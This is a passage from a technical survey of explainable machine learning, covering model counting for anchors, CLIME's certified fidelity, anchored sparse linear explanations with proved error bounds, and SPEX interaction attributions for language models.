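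Two rules with high precision can contradict each other. Over all 16 bank inputs, "if A is true, yes" and "if U is false, no" both have a precision of 0.75, and a married client whom the bank has contacted matches both. Raising the precision threshold makes such conflicts rarer but does not rule them out. Marques-Silva objects to this defect in model-agnostic explanations.

### Checking rules by counting solutions

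In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked anchors without sampling inputs. They wrote the model, the rule and the set of valid inputs as one Boolean formula. For a rule that explains a yes, precision is then a ratio of two counts:

precision = (solutions in which the output is yes)/(all solutions)

For "A is true" in the bank model, this gives 6/8. Adding the bank's two constraints to the formula gives 3/3.

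The method needs a model that converts into a formula of manageable size. Narodytska and colleagues used binarised neural networks, in which each neuron adds up inputs of +1 or −1, rescales the sum and outputs its sign. Because the sum is a whole number, the rescaling only sets a whole-number threshold. The neuron therefore tests whether at least k of its inputs have the required sign, which a Boolean formula can express. For example, a neuron that adds A, B and U and outputs yes when the sum is positive reproduces the bank model exactly.

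Even for small networks with about 25 neurons per layer, the formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables. Writing them requires knowing every weight in the network, so the check cannot be used on a model that can only be queried.

Narodytska and colleagues computed anchors for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The Anchors method estimated the precision of these rules at about 0.99 on average. The table shows the average gap between that estimate and the precision found by counting. "Nearby inputs" match the rule and differ from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features.

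| Dataset | Gap over all matching inputs | Gap over nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult census | 0.34 | 0.20 |

They conclude that Anchors' estimates are too optimistic. But part of each gap may come from a difference in weighting, as with the 0.75 and 0.83 in the bank example. The count gives every combination of feature values equal weight, while Anchors copies values from real rows. The gaps therefore do not show that Anchors' confidence bounds failed, but they do show that a precision of 0.99 can mislead a user who reads it as a statement about all possible inputs.

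The counts were also approximate, since exact counting was too slow. The counter, ApproxMC3, was guaranteed to come within a factor of 1.8 of each true count with probability at least 0.8. A ratio of two such counts could be wrong by a factor of 3.24, so the guarantee alone is not enough to distinguish a precision of 0.65 from one of 0.99. The finding therefore depends on the counter's accuracy in practice. Its errors in earlier tests were about 4%, and Narodytska and colleagues found similar accuracy for the ratios in preliminary experiments.

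They noted that sampling would be very efficient when every combination of features is allowed, but that drawing inputs and rejecting the invalid ones fails under general constraints. CLIME's samplers can handle such constraints.

### True fidelity and CLIME's guarantee

Shrotri and colleagues define the true fidelity ρ of a surrogate g as

ρ = (admissible inputs on which g and the model give the same class)/(all admissible inputs)

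With a formula of hundreds of variables, nobody can list all the admissible inputs. CLIME instead computes an estimate ρ̂ from a sample, with the guarantee that

(1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ with probability at least 1 − δ

where the user chooses ε and δ. If the true fidelity is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the estimate lies between 0.72 and 0.88 with at least the chosen probability. The sample must be separate from the perturbations used to fit the surrogate, which would otherwise tend to score too well. CLIME draws new inputs for this purpose.

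The margin is a percentage of ρ, so a low fidelity takes a lot of computation to measure. If ρ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the estimate has to be within 0.001 of the true value. But a user who would reject any surrogate with a fidelity below 0.1 doesn't need to distinguish 0.05 from 0.01. CLIME therefore first checks whether the fidelity is high enough to be worth measuring.

### The threshold check

The user sets a threshold γ. CLIME draws a fixed number of admissible inputs, N, and counts how often the surrogate and the model agree. If the share is at most γ, it reports failure and stops. The check has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

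- It reports failure if ρ is at most γ − ε.
- It lets the surrogate pass if ρ is at least γ + ε.

The calculation of N must allow for a sampler that is only almost uniform. CLIME requests samples with a tolerance of ε/2, so uneven sampling can raise or lower the expected share of agreements by a factor of at most 1 + ε/2. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.8, which should fail, may appear to have a fidelity of 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84. That leaves a gap of 0.06 below the threshold. A surrogate with a fidelity of 1, which should pass, may appear to have 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952, which leaves a gap of 0.052 above it. The smaller gap determines the sample size:

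ν = min[γ − (1 + ε/2)(γ − ε), (γ + ε)/(1 + ε/2) − γ]

N = ln(1/δ)/(2ν²)

The formula for N comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the average of N independent draws differs from its expected value by ν or more. The table uses γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05.

| ε | ν | Samples | Must fail if ρ is at most | Must pass if ρ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0524 | 546 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
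| 0.05 | 0.0268 | 2,081 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | about 50,000 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves ν, and because N depends on 1/ν², the number of samples rises by a factor of 3.8. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra samples than reducing ε, since δ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 doubles the number of samples, to 1,092 for ε = 0.1.

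At ε = 0.1, only a perfect surrogate is guaranteed to pass. If the sampler were exactly uniform, a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95 would still almost always pass, because its measured fidelity would rarely fall as low as 0.9. A surrogate with a fidelity of exactly 0.9 would pass about half the time. Users who want a guarantee for good but imperfect surrogates need a smaller ε or a lower threshold.

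Allowing for uneven sampling requires many more samples. With an exactly uniform sampler, the gap would be the full 0.1 and 150 samples would be enough. The allowance also assumes that the sampler has a tolerance of ε/2, or 0.05 here. This tolerance is far smaller than those covered by UniGen's original proof, so the complete guarantee again requires exact sampling.

### Adaptive sampling

If the surrogate passes, CLIME adapts the AA algorithm to estimate its fidelity. *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation* (Dagum, Karp and colleagues, 1995) presents the original algorithm, which was designed for quantities between 0 and 1. Each sampled input counts as 1 if the surrogate and the model agree and 0 if they don't, so the average is the fidelity estimate.

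The difficulty is that the number of samples needed depends on the unknown fidelity. The algorithm deals with this in three steps. It first makes a rough estimate of the average, then uses that estimate to decide how many samples it needs to estimate the variance. Finally, it uses both results to choose the size of the last sample and returns that sample's average. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, give the total number of samples as at most a constant times

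max(σ², ερ)/(ε²ρ²) × ln(2/δ)

where σ² is the variance, which equals ρ(1 − ρ) for agreements. For ε = 0.1, this bound is nine times as large at a fidelity of 0.5 as at 0.9, and about 890 times as large at 0.01. The threshold check avoids most of this cost by stopping early when fidelity is low.

Dagum and colleagues proved that any method that gives the same guarantee without prior knowledge of the quantity needs at least a constant fraction of this number of samples. The constant can still matter in practice. Mnih and colleagues developed a rule that checks after each new sample whether it can stop, and it used fewer samples than AA in their tests on averages of uniform random numbers. They think this is because AA uses some of its samples only for intermediate estimates, while their rule uses every sample in the final answer.

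Both methods assume independent draws from the correct distribution. CLIME's version extends the guarantee to almost-uniform samples by running the estimation with tighter tolerances of 0.4ε, because the errors from uneven sampling and from chance multiply. If the user allows an error of 10% and each source contributes 4%, the result could be too high by a factor of 1.04 × 1.04 ≈ 1.08, which is within that limit.

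### Features and running time

Neither formula includes the number of features. A surrogate for four features and one for 400 both need 546 samples for the threshold check with ε = 0.1, because each sample is used only to check whether the two classes agree. By contrast, the number of perturbations that Garreau and von Luxburg found sufficient for LIME's weights was about 3 × 10¹⁷ for four features.

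However, each sample may take longer to obtain. With ten independent copies of the bank's rules, rejection sampling would need about 10 million draws to get 546 admissible inputs, compared with about 1,456 draws for a single copy.

The model must also run on every sample. If one run takes a second, the threshold check takes about nine minutes for ε = 0.1 and 35 minutes for ε = 0.05, not counting the runs needed for the adaptive estimate or to fit the surrogate.

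### Comparison with model counting

Shrotri and colleagues compared CLIME's estimator with ApproxMC on 150 of the formulas from Narodytska and colleagues' study, using the same tolerance and confidence for both. CLIME's estimator was faster on every formula and 7.5 times faster on average (geometric mean). Its advantage grew with tighter margins.

The large advantage of CLIME's estimator is unsurprising, since it only runs the network, while ApproxMC has to analyse the whole of it. The comparison supports sampling over counting for this task, even when the network's weights are available. But all 150 formulas describe anchors for small binarised networks, not weighted sums fitted to large models. The test therefore doesn't show how long the estimator takes when the model is slow to run or the user's constraints are hard to sample from.

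### What a certified fidelity leaves open

The guarantee applies to the region described by the user's formula, with every admissible input weighted equally. It also covers only one measurement at a time. If a user measures 20 regions with δ = 0.05, up to one estimate on average will fall outside its margin. Picking the region with the highest score makes an overestimate more likely. Dividing δ by 20 restores 95% confidence for the whole set and, as calculated above, only doubles the samples needed for the threshold check.

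The score measures how often the surrogate and the model assign the same class, not how accurate the surrogate's weights are. On the bank's six admissible inputs, surrogates that split the weight between A and B very differently all have a fidelity of 1. A larger sample would not reveal these differences, because the assigned classes always agree.

The relative uncertainty about errors can also be large when fidelity is high. If ρ is 0.98 and ε is 0.05, the estimate can range from 0.93 to 1, so the measured error rate can range from 0 to 7%. A user who cares about errors could apply the estimator to disagreements instead, but with ε = 0.1, the formula above suggests that measuring an error rate of 0.02 takes about 480 times as many samples as measuring a fidelity of 0.98.

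Fidelity can also mislead when a model's outputs are unbalanced. If a model outputs "no" for 90% of the admissible inputs, a surrogate that always outputs "no" has a fidelity of 0.9 but explains nothing. In the small bank model, that surrogate scores only 0.5 over the six admissible inputs, so the perfect score of the surrogate "yes exactly when A" is a real improvement.

The same comparison is missing for CLIME's results on the real bank data. In the paper's main text, Shrotri and colleagues do not report the fidelity of a constant answer or how often the forests predicted "no" on the sampled inputs. A constant answer might therefore have scored almost as well as the explanations, both before and after the user narrowed the region.

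Adding this baseline would take almost no computation. The model has already run on every sampled input, so the user only has to count how often it gave the more common answer. CLIME's estimator works for the average of any yes/no quantity, so it can also compute a margin of error for the baseline. Burger's skill score makes a similar comparison for numerical outputs.

A model's owner can design it so that misleading explanations still have high fidelity. In an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, a model uses race to classify real cases but switches to a harmless feature whenever an input looks artificial. Most of LIME's perturbations look artificial, so a surrogate that uses the harmless feature matches the model on them. Shrotri and colleagues point out that an accurate fidelity score alone is not enough to detect this attack.

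Changing the region that CLIME samples can expose a model's hidden use of race. One test used a dataset about reoffending and limited the samples to inputs that differed in at most h features from each of the explained input's three nearest neighbours. With h = 2, race was the top feature in 60% of 200 explanations. With h of 5 or more, the top feature was almost always a harmless one, which LIME ranked first in all 200 of its explanations. For a model that was not built to mislead explanation methods, the top features hardly changed with h.

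## Sparse linear explanations with a proved error bound

Fidelity covers a whole region, but someone reading the explanation of a single decision may care more about its relevance error, the chance that an input that matches the explanation gets a different output. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove that, for one kind of weighted sum, the fidelity error bounds the relevance error. Their method needs only query access to the model. *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2025) took the same approach to models with numerical outputs, and the 2026 paper extends it to classifiers.

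### Reasons that hold with high probability

A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set of the input's feature values that keeps the output unchanged with at least a chosen probability δ. It can be shorter than a sufficient reason. For the bank's client, "A is true" is enough if δ is 0.7, whereas every sufficient reason over all 16 inputs needs two features.

These shorter reasons are harder to find, partly because fixing one more feature can make the output less certain. For example, a married client whom the bank has contacted before has A and B true and U false. The model outputs yes for this client and for half of all 16 inputs, but fixing U as false lowers that share to a quarter. The deletion algorithm can therefore fail, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that even finding a reason with no redundant features is NP-hard for decision trees.

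Sampling makes it easy to check a single set of features. Suppose the set keeps the output either with probability at least δ or with probability below δ − γ. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that 2 ln 3/γ² random inputs are enough to tell which is true, correctly at least two times in three. With γ = 0.1, that is 220 model runs. Searching for a set is still hard, because checking every choice of five features out of forty would take about 145 million runs, even at this low confidence.

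Faster methods exist for some simpler models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) relaxes the definition slightly, which makes it possible to compute explanations of linear models efficiently. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (2026) introduces algorithms for decision trees, decision lists and decision sets. Neither result helps someone who can only query the model.

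### Short rules from a constraint solver

The constraint-programming method that Koriche and coauthors published in 2024 works on any classifier. It treats an explanation as a rule that classifies every input. For the bank's client, the rule "A and B" outputs yes when both are true and no otherwise. The method draws random inputs, records the classifier's outputs and uses a solver to search for the rule with at most k features that disagrees with those outputs least often.

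The proof bounds the relevance error by the rule's overall error rate, but only on average over the inputs that users might want explained. With 60 features, k = 5, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 4,800 samples.

For a particular input, the relevance error can be much higher than the error rate. If a rule matches 1% of inputs and is wrong on all of them, those mistakes add only 0.01 to its error rate, but its relevance error is 1. In the bank model, the rules "A" and "A and B" each misclassify four of the 16 inputs. The solver therefore ranks them equally, although the relevance error is 0.25 for "A" and 0 for "A and B".

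Koriche and coauthors tested the method on neural networks for 25 datasets, with k = 5 and 1,000 samples per explanation. The average relevance error was below 20% on 20 datasets, and lower than that of Anchors on all 25. The comparison is probably biased towards the new method, because it used uniformly random inputs to measure errors, while Anchors normally copies values from real records. Some Anchors rules also predicted a different output from the one being explained.

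Anchors took less than a second per explanation. The constraint solver averaged about 60 seconds, which was the time limit, on 16 datasets. Many of its rules were therefore only the best found within the limit, whereas the guarantee assumes an optimal rule.

### Weighted sums that match the model's output

The 2026 method replaces the rule with a weighted sum and gives a bound for each input separately. It codes every feature as +1 or −1 and assumes that the model's output f lies between −1 and 1. An extra feature that always equals 1 lets the sum include a constant. An explanation w must meet two conditions:

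- At most k weights are non-zero, and the constant counts as one of them.
- The weighted sum equals the model's output at the explained input x, so w·x = f(x).

Koriche and colleagues call such an explanation anchored, a term unrelated to the Anchors method. They measure the difference between two outputs a and b as (a − b)²/4, which is 1 if a and b are opposite classes and 0 if they are the same class. The two errors are then

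relevance error R(w) = average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over inputs z with w·z = w·x

fidelity error F(w) = average of (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all inputs z

For the bank's client, with k = 3 and all 16 inputs equally likely, the best anchored explanation gives A, B and U a weight of 1/3 each. It outputs 1 for the client, as the model does. Its output matches the model's whenever A, B and U all agree, and is off by 2/3 on the other three quarters of the inputs. The fidelity error is therefore 3/4 × (2/3)²/4 = 1/12.

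Without the second condition, the best weights are LIME's 1/2 each. Their fidelity error is only 1/16, but the sum they give for the client differs from the model's output by 0.5. Both explanations have a relevance error of 0, because every input with the same sum as the client has A, B and U true.

Weights can also cancel out. With weights of 1, 1 and −1 on A, B and U, the client's sum is 1, but so is the sum for an input where only A or only B is true, even though each of these inputs shares only one of the client's three values. The model outputs no for both, so the relevance error is 2/3.

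### Why minimising relevance error is hard

Because of this cancelling, the hardness proof of Wäldchen and colleagues for sets of features does not apply directly to weighted sums. Koriche and colleagues prove hardness for weighted sums when the model is a neural network. They first divide the inputs with the same sum as x into equally large groups, each with fixed values for the features that have non-zero weights. The relevance error is the average of the groups' errors, so at least one group has an error no higher than the relevance error.

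This group may not contain x, so the proof builds networks in which, if any group has a low enough error, some group that contains x does too. To stop an explanation from using features outside the intended choice, the proof replaces each of those features with k + 1 new ones, which affect the network's output only through whether an even or odd number of them are true. An explanation with k features leaves at least one of these k + 1 free, so it gives no information about whether the number is even or odd. Finding a good weighted sum is then as hard as finding a good set of features, which makes the problem NP^PP-hard.

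### From fidelity error to relevance error

Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead. They favour inputs close to x by drawing each input with probability proportional to e^(−σh), where h is the number of features that differ from x. This is equivalent to changing each feature of x independently with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 50% for σ = 0, 27% for σ = 1 and 5% for σ = 3.

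The proof that links the two errors has three steps:

1. On every input z with w·z = w·x, the weighted sum outputs exactly f(x). Its error there is therefore the difference between f(z) and f(x), which is what the relevance error measures.
2. The fidelity error includes these errors and adds those on all other inputs, which can't be negative. The relevance error is therefore at most F(w)/P, where P is the probability of drawing an input with w·z = w·x.
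3. An input has the same sum as x if it agrees with x on every feature with a non-zero weight. Each feature agrees independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so P is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

Together these give

R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × F(w)

For k = 5, the factor is 32 under uniform sampling, about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. Unlike the 2024 guarantee, this bound holds for every explained input. A low relevance error does not guarantee a low fidelity error, because the explanation can fit badly elsewhere. Minimising fidelity error can therefore miss good explanations.

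### When the bound is informative

The relevance error never exceeds 1, so a limit above 1 is useless. A stricter test compares the limit with a constant explanation, which puts all the weight on the constant feature and always outputs f(x). This explanation satisfies both conditions but gives the user no information about the features. The table shows this comparison for the bank's client and the weights of 1/3.

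| σ | Factor for k = 3 | Fidelity error | Limit on relevance error | Relevance error of the constant "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.066 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.007 |

The true relevance error of the three-feature explanation is 0 in every row. The proved limit becomes much tighter as σ grows, but the constant's error shrinks faster, because the model outputs yes for almost all inputs close to the client. The limit is below the constant's error only at σ = 1, and by a small margin.

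The bound was also loose on real data. At k = 5 and σ = 1, average fidelity errors for classifiers ranged from about 0.11 to 0.23. These gave bounds on the relevance error of between 0.5 and just over 1, while the measured relevance errors were between 0.01 and 0.23. For models with numerical outputs, the bounds were 0.12 or less, but even a bound of 0.1 allows a typical difference of about 0.6 between outputs on a scale from −1 to 1.

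Given an explanation of a classifier's output, one can get a tighter error bound than the theorem's by fixing the values of the explanation's k features, sampling the other features and counting how often the output changes. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 new queries give an upper bound within 0.05 of the observed rate, with 95% confidence. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to search for explanations by fidelity error than as a guarantee for the explanation found.

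### Two solvers

Finding the best k weights is NP-hard, even with a fixed sample of inputs. Koriche and colleagues offer an exact solver and a fast approximate one.

The exact method is a mixed-integer program. All weights must lie between −1 and 1, and each feature has a yes/no variable that determines whether its weight can be nonzero. At most k of these variables can be yes. The solver searches the possible choices of features and discards groups of choices that provably can't contain the best one.

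The approximate method, iterative hard thresholding, starts from the constant explanation. It repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error, then replaces them with the nearest set of weights that satisfies both conditions. Finding this nearest set is fast and exact, so every intermediate result is a valid explanation.

In the table, v is the lowest fidelity error that any explanation allowed by the exact method achieves on the sample, and c is the factor (1 + e^(−σ))^k.

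| | Mixed-integer programming | Iterative hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on relevance error | c × (v + ε) | c × [(1 + 81k cosh²(σ/2)) × v + ε] |
| Effect of σ on the samples needed | None | Grows roughly as e^(2σ) when σ is large |
| Worst-case running time | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Time per explanation in tests | From 0.09 s to the 120 s limit | 0.06 to 0.14 s |

The proof requires about 2.9 million samples for the exact method with k = 5, 100 features, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. The factor c also multiplies ε, so at σ = 1 a margin of ε = 0.1 adds 0.48 to the limit on relevance error. Reducing that 0.48 to 0.1 would take about 66 million samples.

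The approximate method's guarantee is much weaker. At k = 5 and σ = 1, its error bound multiplies v by about 2,500. Even on the easiest dataset tested, the average fidelity error was about 0.001, which gives a bound above 1. The proof would also require on the order of 10¹¹ samples for the Adult census data with ε = 0.01, whereas the measured errors levelled off at 5,000 samples.

### Experiments

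Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 datasets, eight with two classes and eight with numerical outputs. They explained ten inputs from each dataset, 160 tasks in total, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples per task. They compared their solvers with LIME and with MAPLE, which fits a weighted sum to the samples that a random forest groups with the explained input.

The two solvers produced almost equally good explanations. Their average fidelity errors agreed to three decimal places on 12 datasets and differed by at most 6% on the others. The exact solver proved its answer optimal on all 100 tasks with up to 69 yes/no features, but on only two of the 60 tasks with 149 or more. Iterative hard thresholding took about a tenth of a second even with 1,652 features, though it ran on a graphics processor and the exact solver did not.

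MAPLE often used far more than five features and still failed to match the model's output on 84% of tasks. LIME kept to five features but failed to match the output on all 160 tasks. The average gap between LIME's weighted sum and the model's output ranged from 0.03 to 0.78 across the datasets. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was above 1, so the weighted sum either had the wrong sign or overshot the correct output by more than 1.

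LIME nevertheless had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver in many tasks. This advantage was strongly correlated with the gap (r = 0.92). Much of the correlation arises because, under uniform sampling, making the best fit on k given features match the model's output adds exactly gap²/(4k) to the fidelity error. For the bank's client, this is 0.5²/12 = 1/48, the difference between 1/12 and 1/16.

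LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Its error was 1.3 times as high at the median. The table gives averages measured on new samples.

| Dataset | Fidelity error: exact solver | Fidelity error: LIME | Relevance error: exact solver | Relevance error: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| Adult census | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
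| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |

With ten inputs per dataset, the results varied widely. On the Adult data, the standard deviations were as large as the averages. The evidence comes from the consistency across datasets rather than from any single row.

The methods' relevance errors probably differ because they choose different features. The two explanations for the bank's client show that missing the model's output does not itself raise the relevance error. For the married client, with k = 1 and uniform sampling, A, B and U fit equally well if the weighted sum doesn't have to match the output, so a method may choose U. But this client's value of U pushes the output towards no, and "U is false" has a relevance error of 0.75. An anchored fit has to match the output of yes, so it chooses A or B, each with a relevance error of 0.25.

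On all four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their solvers had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. The proved bound does not cover LIME, because the first step of the proof needs an anchored explanation. On a dataset about cancer drugs, LIME's relevance error was 5.2 times its fidelity error, above the bound's factor of 4.8.

### What constraints would change

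The sampling distribution changes each feature independently, so users can't add constraints, which even simple data can require. The tests turned each numerical column into four yes/no features, one for each quarter of its values, and exactly one of the four should be true. At σ = 1, independent changes preserve this for a given column only 40% of the time. The California housing data has eight such columns, so about one in 1,500 sampled inputs describes a possible record. A set of 5,000 contains three or four such inputs, so the measured errors mostly reflect how the network behaves on impossible ones.

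Koriche and colleagues suggest treating each column as one feature with several values. The proof of the bound would hold, because the columns would still vary independently. Rules that link columns, like the one on A and B, would need a different distribution.

One candidate distribution still favours nearby inputs but includes only admissible ones. CLIME's sampler, WAPS, can already draw from it, because WAPS weights each input by the product of its feature values' weights. A feature value would have weight 1 if it matches the explained input and e^(−σ) otherwise.

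The first two steps of the proof would still hold, provided the explained input is itself admissible, because neither uses independence. The third step would fail, but the user could instead calculate the probability that an admissible input shares the explanation's k values. This probability is a ratio of two weighted counts, both available from the formula that WAPS compiles.

For the bank, weights of 1/2 on A and B have a fidelity error of 0 over the six equally likely admissible inputs, so the relevance error is provably 0 too. Over all 16 inputs, the same explanation has a fidelity error of 1/8 and a factor of 4, which guarantees only that the relevance error is at most 1/2. Constraints can also make the factor larger. For a client who is a student, an explanation that uses only S has a factor of 2 when the features are independent but 3 over the admissible inputs, because only two of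 those six inputs describe students.

In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel instead use random forests to estimate the probability that a prediction stays the same when some features are fixed. Their method doesn't require independent features, but it replaces the exact count with an estimate learned from data.

Constraints would cause more problems for iterative hard thresholding than for the exact solver. The exact solver's sampling guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the draws are independent. The proof for iterative hard thresholding also requires that the sums on the sample change whenever a few weights change in a way that keeps the explanation anchored. In the bank's data, shifting weight from A to B doesn't change these sums, so the proof doesn't apply. The exact solver would still find an optimal explanation but, like CLIME,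 could split the weight between A and B arbitrarily.

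## SPEX: explaining language models within a query budget

Koriche and colleagues query the model 5,000 times per explanation. With a large language model that takes a second per query, this would take almost an hour and a half. Prompts also have more features, because each word or passage can be one. A 300-word prompt has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of words, or about 10⁹⁰.

Words also affect the output in combination. In "Her acting never fails to impress", hiding "never" turns praise into criticism. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out that methods that score each word separately miss this interaction and credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), searches for the combinations that matter most.

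### From a masked prompt to a sum of terms

SPEX masks some features by replacing them with a placeholder token, runs the model and records one number. For a sentiment classifier, this number is the score for "positive". For a model that writes answers, it measures how probable the original answer remains after masking. SPEX is model-agnostic, but in this second case it needs a provider that reveals probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to models that return only text by scoring how much the generated answer deteriorates.

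The recorded number is a function of the mask. With +1 for a visible feature and −1 for a hidden one, any such function is a weighted sum of products:

f(x) = Σ c(T) × ∏ xᵢ

The sum runs over all sets T of features, and each product runs over the features in T. The weights c(T) are called Fourier coefficients. Those for sets of two or more features describe interactions.

In the bank model, let true stand for visible and false for hidden. Then

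f = (A + B + U − ABU)/2

When A, B and U are all true, their sum is 3, and the product term brings the output down to 1. Only four of the 16 coefficients are non-zero. LIME's surrogate, (A + B + U)/2, omits only the product term.

### Few terms from few queries

Calculating every coefficient directly takes all 2ⁿ outputs. If only a few are non-zero, well-chosen masks can find them with fewer queries. For the bank model, start with these four:

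| A | B | U | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

U always equals A × B here, so the product ABU is always 1 and cannot be distinguished from the constant term. The average output, −1/2, is the sum of the coefficients of the constant, S, ABU and ABUS. Multiplying the outputs by A, B or U before averaging gives 1/2 each time, which is also a sum of four coefficients.

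To find which term causes the −1/2, we repeat the four queries with A reversed, which changes the sign of every term that contains A. The average becomes +1/2, so the term is ABU or ABUS. Reversing S instead leaves the average at −1/2, so the term does not contain S and is ABU. The same 12 outputs identify A, B and U as the other three terms.

This works because each average contains only one non-zero coefficient. SPEX handles overlaps by using three random designs, so terms that overlap in one are usually separate in another. It subtracts each term it identifies, which may expose others, and repeats the process.

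Reversing one feature at a time would take hundreds of repeats for a long prompt. SPEX instead reverses groups of features chosen with an error-correcting code, a tool for repairing corrupted messages, and identifies the term from the pattern of sign changes. Kang and colleagues prove that this decoding succeeds if the number of features in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they set to 5. They leave a theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work.

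The number of queries is roughly

3 × 2ᵇ × t × log₂ n

where b controls how many terms SPEX can separate. With b = 8, SPEX makes 35,328 queries for a 300-word prompt and 43,008 for 1,000 words. Setting b to 4 divides these numbers by 16. For 14 features or fewer, the planned number at b = 8 exceeds the number of possible masks, so querying them all takes less work.

### Tests on reviews and questions

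Kang and colleagues explained how DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews and how a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 200 questions. The questions came from DROP, which requires operations such as counting over a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives faithfulness, measured as R² on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. A score below 0 means the explanation predicts the model's output less accurately than always guessing the average. Banzhaf values are similar to Shapley values but weight all masks equally.

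| Task and input length | Queries | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
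| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX scored highest in every row, though its lead was narrow on the longer DROP passages. Shapley values are not designed to predict outputs on random masks, so SHAP's negative scores are weaker evidence against it than they appear. On the bank model, SPEX's four terms would score 1, LIME's weighted sum 0.75 and Shapley values used as weights 0.67.

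The test also uses random masks, which almost always hide between 120 and 180 words of a 300-word review. A high score therefore doesn't show that the explanation is accurate for small edits to the original.

On short inputs, regressions that include every interaction up to a fixed size did about as well as SPEX. They become infeasible on longer inputs, since 100 features have 75 million sets of five.

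In one HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction contained exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) are cautious about such agreement because the annotators marked only a set of facts, not how the facts combine. They also note that SPEX, which Yu helped develop, has been tested on only a handful of datasets, and that researchers find complex interactions hard to interpret.

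Another test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction among those two words and the words "pulling" and "lever".

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked this with ordinary text in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports SPEX's finding that "trolley" alone was not responsible. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would help show whether all four words were needed.

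### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to fewer queries

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of three words has a large coefficient, for example, its pairs and single words usually do too. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. It draws random masks, hiding each feature with probability 1/2, and queries the model.
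2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees trained in sequence, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.
3. It converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients, which takes no further queries.
4. It keeps the largest coefficients and, if this helps, refits them to the recorded outputs.

To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues listed the feature sets with the largest coefficients for 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one feature at a time from each set and checked whether the smaller set was also on the list. On average, over 80% of the smaller sets were. But they obtained the coefficients by running SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9, so the evidence comes from functions that a sparse sum fits well.

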